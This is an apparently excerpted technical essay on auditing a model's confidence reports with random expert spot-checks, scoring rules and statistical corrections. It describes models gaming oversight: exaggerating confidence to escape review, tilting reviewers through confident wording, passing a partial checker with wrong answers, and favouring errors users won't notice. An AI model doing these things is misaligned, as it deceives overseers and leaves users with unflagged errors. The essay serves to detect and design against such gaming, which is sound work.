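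Scaling up the score does not help here, although it reduces the effect of an escape benefit. Multiplying every payment by ten multiplies both the honest margin and the reward for swaying the reviewer by ten.

The direct remedy is to hide the report from reviewers, along with anything that reveals it. If spot-checks arrive in their own queue, reviewers know that those outputs had high reports, so the 400 spot-checks should be mixed in with the 2,000 doubtful outputs. Confident wording in an output can have the same effect as a reported number. *Grounded but Not Immune* cites findings that language-model graders give lower scores to expressions of uncertainty and higher scores to appeals to authority, even when their instructions warn against this.

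An operator can test for leakage by showing reviewers the same outputs with different reports attached. Della Penna points out that such tests can prove leakage exists but can't prove it is small, because a better test might find more. Only the design of the process can guarantee an upper limit on leakage.

### Labels for every released output

A cheap label on every released output could make random review unnecessary. The table compares four sources of such labels, and its two middle columns use the uncorrected label. The proxy signal's error rates come from a simulation described below, and the other error rates are illustrative. The last column gives the variance of the corrected score at a belief of 0.97, as a multiple of the variance with perfect labels on every output.

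| Label | Wrong outputs passed | Correct outputs failed | Best report at belief 0.97 | Best report at belief 0.72 | Noise after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who errs | 10% | 5% | 0.92 | 0.71 | 3.3 |
| Automatic grader | 20% | 10% | 0.88 | 0.70 | 7.5 |
| Proxy signal | 33% | 33% | 0.66 | 0.57 | 70 |
| No complaint within a month | 80% | 1% | 0.98 | 0.94 | 15 |

A perfect expert who reviews only 5% of outputs gives a noise multiple of 20. A mediocre grader that labels every output, or even a record of complaints, would be less noisy. Whether either can replace the expert depends on whether the operator knows the substitute's error rates and whether the model can predict the substitute's errors.

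### Automatic graders and what training does to them

Language models grade other models' outputs at large scale. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that most users either treat these grades as correct or apply rough corrections. Its method estimates a model's accuracy using the grader's rates of false passes and true passes, and lets those rates differ between kinds of output.

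Error rates measured before training may not hold afterward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen2 model to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The automatic checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with only the last two digits right, so copying the hint passed the check. After 20 rounds of training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

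When the checker accepts an answer, its records look the same whether the answer is right or wrong, and so does everything a developer computes from them, including training updates. The paper proves that no monitor limited to these records can reliably detect the wrong answers. No training adjustment based on them can guarantee fewer wrong answers without also risking the correct ones.

The paper's remedy is to audit accepted answers at random. From the audits, the developer estimates which change to the model would make accepted wrong answers more likely, and plans a training adjustment in the opposite direction. The developer then removes any part of the adjustment that would change how fast the acceptance rate is rising, and applies the rest. Because this adjustment doesn't immediately affect the acceptance rate, any fall it causes in accepted wrong answers brings an equal rise in accepted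 correct ones.

When the developer audited every accepted answer, 97.2% of the model's test answers were correct, compared with 95.2% when the developer audited a random quarter of them. The estimated correction is unbiased if every accepted answer has some chance of an audit and the developer divides each audited error's contribution by its known audit probability, as with the confidence score.

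The experiment was an easy test of partial auditing. The model could copy the hint in every prompt, so a quarter of the accepted answers was enough to include many examples of this trick. Errors that are rare and varied would be harder to correct. The theory assumes that the checker never rejects a correct answer. If the checker does reject some, the operator has to audit rejections too.

A grader can replace random expert review if it fully defines correctness, as an exact match does for whole-number mathematics answers, or if its errors are known and training gives the model no way to exploit them. A model trained against a partial check learns to pass it, which doesn't always require a correct answer.

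### Predicting a proxy

Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, avoid random decisions by changing what the experts forecast. A company choosing between two products has its own rough evidence about how well each would sell. Without seeing this evidence, experts forecast what it shows, and the company pays them according to a proper scoring rule. Since the score doesn't depend on which product the company launches, it can always launch the more promising one.

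In their simulation, the company's evidence was correct two-thirds of the time. The agents learned to forecast that evidence, and the company learned to turn their forecasts into a choice. Together they did about as well as an ideal reasoner with all of the agents' information.

A company with no evidence of its own could pay one expert a share of the profit and use that expert's evidence as the proxy. It could also use evidence from two experts, paying them for agreeing with each other and penalizing blind agreement. In every version, the proxy has to be correlated with the real outcome, independent of the forecasters' evidence given that outcome, and safe from collusion.

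For confidence reports, the proxy could be a quick look by a junior reviewer who is right two-thirds of the time. A model with belief q that its output is correct would forecast a pass with probability (1 + q)/3, and the operator would recover the belief from a forecast r as 3r − 1. Exaggerating a belief by 0.1 moves the forecast by only 0.033, so the penalty shrinks from 0.01 to 0.0011.

The operator also needs to know how the proxy relates to correctness. In the simulation, the company learned this by observing how each chosen product turned out. An operator who never learns whether released outputs are correct would need expert labels on a random sample of them. The forecasters in the simulation also couldn't change the products, whereas a model can write its outputs to please the junior reviewer.

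### Waiting for complaints and failures

If every error in a released output eventually surfaces, for example because a customer complains, the operator can eventually score every output and needs no random reviews to keep reports honest.

Usually only some errors surface. Suppose users complain about 20% of wrong outputs and 1% of correct ones, and the operator treats silence as proof of correctness. The best report is then 0.94 for the doubtful outputs and 0.80 even for an output that is certainly wrong.

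With the surrogate correction, complaints alone could keep reports honest. If users complain about 20% of errors, the score for an output reported at 0.95 would have to be 10 points lower after a complaint than without one, compared with the 38 points that a 5% review rate requires. But the operator must know the complaint rate. If the operator assumes 20% and users complain about only 10% of errors, the best report for a belief of 0.72 becomes 0.87. The operator can measure the rate only by checking some outputs that drew no complaint.

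Training on complaints also favours errors that users don't notice. A wrong output that nobody will question gets a higher reward than a correct one that a few users will dispute, for the same reason that invented citations were rewarded more than correct answers.

### Correcting a cheap label with random expert checks

Della Penna proposes using a trusted label with probability p and the ordinary one otherwise, which reduces the leakage from ε to (1 − p)ε. A large reduction therefore requires many trusted labels. If the report can tilt a grader by five points, as described above, experts would have to supply 80% of the labels to reduce the tilt to one point, where exaggerating breaks even.

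An operator can do better by giving every output a score from the cheap label and using the random reviews to correct it. Let x be the operator's estimate, between 0 and 1, that the output is correct, based on the cheap label. The score is

2rx − r² always, plus (2r/π)·(ŷ − x) on review,

where ŷ is the expert's verdict, corrected for known error rates. As with the centred score, which is the special case in which x equals the report, the average is 2ry − r², whatever x is.

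Because x cancels, fooling the grader doesn't raise the average score. Suppose a wrong output carries a report of 0.97, and the operator sets x to 0.99 because the grader passes it. The output earns 0.98 if it is released without review. There is a 5% chance that an accurate expert reviews it, which adds a correction of −38.4. The average is −0.94, the same as under full review. This requires the operator to fix x before drawing which outputs to review, and complaints arrive too late to be used in x. The operator could release the confident outputs and draw the ones to check a month later, but then none of their errors would be caught before use.

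The substitute label reduces noise only if the operator converts it into a realistic probability. If the automatic grader in the table fails an output that the model honestly reports at 0.97, the output still has an 80% chance of being correct. Setting x to 0 for that output makes the score much noisier than ignoring the grader. The next table shows the variance for honest reports of 0.97 at a 5% review rate. The better grader passes 10% of wrong outputs and fails 2% of correct ones.

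| Choice of x | Perfect experts | Experts who err | Experts who err, second opinion on fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's report (centred score) | 2.2 | 7.3 | 3.0 |
| Grader's verdict as 0 or 1 | 7.5 | 12.6 | 8.3 |
| Grader's verdict as a probability | 1.9 | 7.0 | 2.7 |
| Better grader, as a probability | 1.1 | 6.2 | 1.9 |

The experts' mistakes add more variance than any of these graders can remove, so an operator should pay for second opinions before paying for a grader.

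## Testing from the spot-checks whether the reports are honest

The spot-checks that make payments reward honest reports also let the operator measure the model's accuracy and judge how far to trust its reports. Suppose one day the model again reports 0.72 for 2,000 outputs and 0.97 for 8,000. Experts review all the doubtful outputs and find 1,200 correct. They also spot-check 400 randomly drawn confident outputs and find 380 correct.

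Of the 2,400 reviewed outputs, 1,580 are correct, or 66%. The model's accuracy is much higher than that, because experts saw every doubtful output but only one confident output in twenty. The operator can correct for this by giving each spot-checked output a weight of 20, as the payments do:

(1,200 + 20 × 380) / 10,000 = 88%.

The estimate uses the reports only to sort the outputs into groups, so it holds even if the reports are dishonest. It does depend on the 400 reviewed outputs having been drawn at random. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* works out what can be concluded from the labels without a random draw. If nobody knows how the 400 outputs came to be reviewed, the 7,600 unreviewed ones could all be wrong or all be right, so the accuracy could be anything from 15.8% to 91.8%.

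Trusting the confident outputs and measuring only the rest does not solve the problem. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) tested this approach by adding up dollar amounts from administrative texts. A rule accepted the machine's more reliable labels unread and people read a sample of the remainder, so errors among the accepted labels went straight into the total. In 3 of 30 test runs at the looser setting, the rule accepted everything, so the range around the total had no width, though the total could still be wrong.

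### The same bias in medical testing

Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives a typical example, the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA is above a threshold, so they know little about cancer in the others. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major journals that found the bias in 54% of them.

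In the review scheme, a report below 0.9 corresponds to a positive diagnostic test, and a wrong output corresponds to the disease. The operator wants to know what share of wrong outputs have reports below 0.9, and what share of correct outputs have reports of 0.9 or higher.

| | Reviewed outputs only | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Errors reported below 0.9 | 800 of 820 (98%) | 800 of 1,200 (67%) |
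| Correct outputs reported at 0.9 or above | 380 of 1,580 (24%) | 7,600 of 8,800 (86%) |

The model reports 0.97 confidence on about 400 errors a day, a third of the total, but it appears to flag nearly all its errors when judged only by the reviewed outputs. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes how studies that verify only positive results similarly overestimate the share of cases a test catches and underestimate the share of healthy people it clears.

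Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains that their method uses the proportions of verified patients with and without the disease to estimate the numbers among unverified patients. Applying the rate of 380 out of 400 to all 8,000 confident outputs is the same calculation.

The correction assumes that verified and unverified patients with the same test result are otherwise alike, which is often false in a hospital. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) considers a model that predicts acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, from ECG recordings. Doctors order the confirming test partly because of clinical information that the recording doesn't contain. The same problem arises when an expert picks odd-looking outputs to review, and an operator can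 avoid it by drawing outputs at random and logging each output's probability of being selected.

### Calibration charts from reviewed outputs

A calibration chart plots the share of outputs that are correct in each band of stated confidence. If experts review nothing above 0.9, the chart leaves out 80% of the outputs in the example. Spot-checks add data above 0.9, but any summary that counts reviewed outputs equally still gives the low-confidence ones too much weight.

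In the example, reports are 12 points too high for the doubtful outputs and 2 points too high for the confident ones. The calibration error is 0.10 averaged over the 2,400 reviewed outputs, but 0.04 averaged over all 10,000. The reviewed outputs can also understate the error. If the reports for the doubtful outputs were exactly right and the confident outputs were correct only 85% of the time, the error would be 0.02 over the reviewed outputs and nearly 0.10 over all outputs.

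A wide band can make an honest model look overconfident. Suppose the band from 0.8 to 1 contains 500 outputs accurately reported at 0.85, all reviewed, and 8,000 accurately reported at 0.97, of which experts check 400. The average report in the band is 0.963, but only 90.3% of its reviewed outputs are correct. The operator should keep outputs with different review probabilities in separate bands, or weight them within the band to correct for the difference, and weight each band by the number of outputs it contains.

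Too many bands also cause trouble. Splitting 400 spot-checks over ten bands leaves 40 in each. Even if every report near 0.97 is accurate, chance alone will put a typical band about 2 percentage points off. Expected calibration error averages the absolute sizes of these gaps, so they don't cancel, and a perfectly calibrated model would show an error of about 0.02.

### How much precision a review floor buys

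With 400 spot-checks and an error rate of 5%, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 400) = 0.011,

or 1.1 percentage points. The accuracy of the confident group is therefore 95%, give or take about 2 points. The overall figure of 88% has a standard error of 0.9 points, all of it from the confident group, since experts reviewed every doubtful output.

If the spot-checks find no errors, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which is too optimistic. The operator can instead find the highest error rate that would still leave a 5% chance of finding no errors. With an error rate e, the chance that all 160 checks are clean is (1 − e)¹⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when e is about 1.9%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks. Up to about 150 of the 8,000 confident outputs could therefore still be wrong each day.

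The last column of the table shows how long it takes to detect that outputs reported at 0.97 are right only 95% of the time. A test with a 5% false alarm rate needs about 540 spot-checks to have an 80% chance of detecting this.

| Review floor | Spot-checks a day | Standard error at 5% errors | Highest plausible error rate after a clean day | Days to detect the 2-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
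| 2% | 160 | 1.7 points | 1.9% | 3.4 |
| 5% | 400 | 1.1 points | 0.75% | 1.3 |
| 10% | 800 | 0.8 points | 0.37% | 0.7 |

Detecting a gap of 1 point instead of 2 takes about 2,000 spot-checks. Precision depends on the number of checks and hardly at all on the share of outputs they cover, so an operator with only 800 confident outputs a day would need weeks to reach the same precision with a 5% floor.

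With separate draws, the number of checks also varies from day to day. Suppose the draw selects 440 confident outputs, of which 418 are correct. The plain weighted estimate is (1,200 + 20 × 418)/10,000, or 95.6%, although the share correct among the checked confident outputs is still 95%. The centred form that Zrnic and Candès use avoids this. With the model's reports as the predictions, the starting count for the confident group is 8,000 × 0.97 = 7,760 correct outputs. The reports imply 426.8 correct outputs among the 440 and experts found 418, so the correction is 20 × −8.8 = −176, and the estimate is 87.8%. Drawing exactly 400 confident outputs also solves the problem.

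The simulation study on verification bias found that corrections are inadequate when there are few false negatives. In the review scheme, these are the wrong outputs that the model reported confidently and a spot-check caught. If the 400 checks catch one, the estimate is 20 confidently reported errors a day, with a plausible range of about 1 to 110.

### Measuring and paying are separate uses

The same labels can be used to reward a model's reports and to measure whether they are honest. Rewards have to be right on average for every possible report, including those the model has not yet tried, whereas a measurement only has to be right for the outputs the model produced. An operator can therefore test a model that nobody trains on the score, such as one bought from a supplier, and can check whether a reward scheme is working without assuming that it does.

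Dividing by the actual number of reviews instead of the expected number distorts payments in small batches. When the score is used only for measurement, this does little harm and usually reduces noise.

Measurement also needs far fewer reviews. With separate draws for separate outputs, seeing from the payments that an honest report of 0.95 scores better than a report of 1 takes about 237,000 reviews of each kind. Testing whether reports of 1 are true takes about 60 spot-checks, because if 5% of those outputs are wrong, there is a 95% chance of finding at least one error, and one error refutes a claim of certainty.

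The best way to allocate the reviews also differs. If the operator wanted only a precise estimate of overall accuracy, the 2,400 reviews would go to about 860 doubtful outputs and 1,540 confident ones. This would cut the standard error from 0.9 to 0.5 points, but experts would find about 420 errors a day instead of 820.

A label can count towards the day's accuracy and still be used for training afterwards, because the model fixed its report before outputs were drawn for review. Testing the retrained model on the same outputs would make it look better than it is, since it has already learned from those labels.

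### Letting confidence choose the sample

Several audits from 2026 use the model's confidence to decide which outputs people check, then use each output's known probability of being checked to remove the resulting bias. Much of this work builds on Zrnic and Candès's active inference. Their ideal rule samples each item in proportion to the typical size of the prediction error on it, and in practice they use the model's uncertainty as a proxy for that size.

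Like the minimum-noise rates for payments, this rule sends the fewest checks to outputs where the model is wrongly certain. Zrnic and Candès therefore mix it with uniform sampling, by default splitting the budget evenly between the two when labels arrive one at a time. In their experiments, the method matched the precision of classical methods with over 80% fewer labels. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) replaces the mixture with an optimisation that guards against poor uncertainty estimates.

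Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, applied the idea to confidence that a language model states in words. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled online requests for politeness, news headlines for their stance on global warming, and articles for political leaning, and gave a probability that each label was right. As human labels came in, a second program learned how the stated confidence related to actual errors and adjusted the sampling, so the method doesn't need calibrated confidence.

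With the model's help, 500 human labels gave estimates as precise as 650 to 2,100 human labels would have given alone. Ranges built from the model's labels alone were supposed to contain the true value 90% of the time, but in the five tasks they did so 0%, 2%, 52%, 69% and 90% of the time. For the stance task, the model's labels gave the wrong direction for the effect under study, although they agreed with people more often there than in the other two settings.

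Gligorić and colleagues warn that the method requires the researcher to fully control which items people label. An operator whose experts skip hard outputs lacks that control.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* simulates a simpler design, the stratified audit by confidence band. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, and got 80.5% right. Because the correct answers were known, the simulation could hide the labels, reveal 200 at a time and compare each estimate with the true value.

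The typical error was 4.56 percentage points when every band got the same number of checks and 2.46 points when each band got checks in proportion to its size. An ideal allocation that uses each band's true accuracy was only slightly better, at 2.41. The equal split did badly because GPT-5.5 put most of its answers into a few bands, so many checks went to small bands that had little effect on the total. A simple random sample that ignored confidence would have had an error of about 2.8 points, so sorting by confidence reduced the error only modestly here, and the equal split increased it.

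The operator can also run a few checks in each band first and use the results to divide the remaining checks among the bands. The final estimate then has to treat the two rounds separately, because the first round's results determined the size of the second round in each band, and pooling them can bias the estimate.

None of the tested models reported confidence accurately enough to replace the spot-checks. On a companion set of questions with images, all eight models were overconfident on average, by between 10 points (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5) and almost 60. Using one model to grade another reduced the number of human labels needed for only 6 of 56 pairs of models on the text questions and for none on the image questions.

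### Audits that can stop at any time

The ordinary 95% range is valid for one look at a sample size chosen in advance, not for an operator who checks the results every day and stops as soon as they seem clear. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) simulated 200 audits of 3,000 agent runs each and recalculated the range after every run. The range contained the true success rate at every look in only 53.5% of the audits. A confidence sequence, a range designed to hold at every look, did so in 99.5%, but was wider.

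The confidence sequence works like a series of bets. For each candidate value of the accuracy, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 and bets that the true value is different. If the candidate is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The operator discards every candidate for which the gambler's money reaches 20, and the remaining candidates form the range.

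Each observation carries a weight of up to 1 divided by the review floor, so the gambler must keep each stake below the floor to avoid going broke. When the floor is low, the bets are small and evidence accumulates slowly.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds directly on active inference and combines this kind of guarantee with an audit rate that adapts to earlier labels but never drops below a floor. In one test, on human judgments from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, its method needed about 870 human labels to narrow the range to 10 points wide, while the best competing method needed about 1,100. A sample of fixed size, examined only once, would need at most about 385, so the freedom to stop at any time more than doubled the number of labels needed.

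Both guarantees assume that the quantity being measured stays the same. A model in training changes with every update, so the operator should freeze it for the audit or start a new sequence after each update. Related outputs can also cause errors if they are treated as independent. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, eight equally good systems worked on ten tasks from each of 40 software repositories. Treating the tasks as independent produced a false difference between systems 18.8% of the time, and grouping them by repository cut this to 3.5%.

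### Tests for errors that a chart can't show

A calibrated report can still ignore something the model could have known. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that reports 0.8 for every answer and is right 80% of the time, but makes all its errors on questions where it confuses minutes with hours.

An honest report already reflects all the information the model has about the output, so the difference between label and report, y − r, should average zero in any group the model could identify. Dey and colleagues' test adds up these differences within groups and compares the totals with what chance would produce. If several answers come from the same prompt, the test first averages their differences, because such answers tend to share mistakes.

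In one simulation, the model's reports matched its accuracy on average at each level, but its accuracy was 5 points higher than reported on one half of the outputs and 5 points lower on the other. In another, the reports were too extreme, at about 0.71 for outputs that were right 65% of the time and 0.29 for outputs right 35% of the time. The table shows how often two tests detected each problem. One test uses only the reports, as a calibration chart does, and the other also uses the subgroups.

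| Labels | Hidden subgroup error, reports only | Hidden subgroup error, with subgroups | Extreme reports, reports only | Extreme reports, with subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 13% | 17% | 12% |
| 500 | 5% | 44% | 68% | 56% |
| 2,000 | 6% | 98% | 99.95% | 99.8% |

Both tests raise a false alarm about 5% of the time. The test that uses only reports never detects the hidden error, however many labels it has. The other test detects it 98% of the time with 2,000 labels, which is five days of spot-checks at a 5% floor. This test can be applied to the 400 confident outputs without weights because they all had the same chance of review, but adding the doubtful outputs requires the weights.

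The subgroups in the simulation were known beforehand. On real answers, Dey and colleagues used a program to search for subgroups, and it found a group of long answers from a Qwen model with an average confidence of 0.92 and an accuracy of 1.2%. In a sample of 20 long answers, all had been cut off at the length limit. A simple rule about length could then catch such answers without any labels.

A test that finds nothing doesn't prove the reports honest. It covers only the groups somebody thought to include, and with 100 labels it misses most errors of this size. In another set of audits, with 75 to 100 prompts each, none of the 1,440 search attempts detected anything. A positive result doesn't prove dishonesty either, because the model may have reported honestly but lacked the information to recognise the group.

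### Symptoms and likely causes

Some checks need no labels. If the model gains from release, a histogram of its reports shows a spike at the cutoff and a gap below it. Another check compares average reports between groups of outputs randomly assigned to two review rates. With 5,000 outputs in each group and reports that vary as they do in the example, the difference in averages has a standard error of 0.002, so a shift of 0.005 would usually be detectable in a day.

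The number of draws should match the log. If 8,000 outputs a day are each drawn independently with 5% probability, the count will be between about 360 and 440 on 95% of days, and a count of 300 almost certainly means that something is wrong. Too few errors can also be a warning. If reports of 0.97 are accurate, 400 spot-checks find about 12 errors on average, and 5 or fewer only about 2% of the time.

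| Symptom | Possible causes | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Reports bunch at or just above the cutoff | The model gains something from release, or it habitually uses a few round numbers | Move the cutoff for a random half of the outputs and see whether the bunch follows |
| Spot-checked accuracy is below stated confidence | The model exaggerates to avoid review, the work has become harder, or reviewers fail correct outputs | See whether the gap is largest just above the cutoff, and get a second opinion on the failures |
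| Reports move when the review rate changes | The model gains something from release, a cap or wrong weight distorts the payments, or the model doubts the stated rate | Recompute the payments from the log, then look for rewards outside the score |
| Spot-checks find few or no failures | The sample is too small, the outputs really are good, reviewers miss errors, or the model can predict the draw | Compare the count with what the reports imply, and mix outputs with known errors into the queue |
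| Logged rates do not match actual draws | Experts left reviews unfinished, someone overrode the draw, or the system logged the wrong probability | Compare counts by band, hour and reviewer, and suspend payments until they agree |
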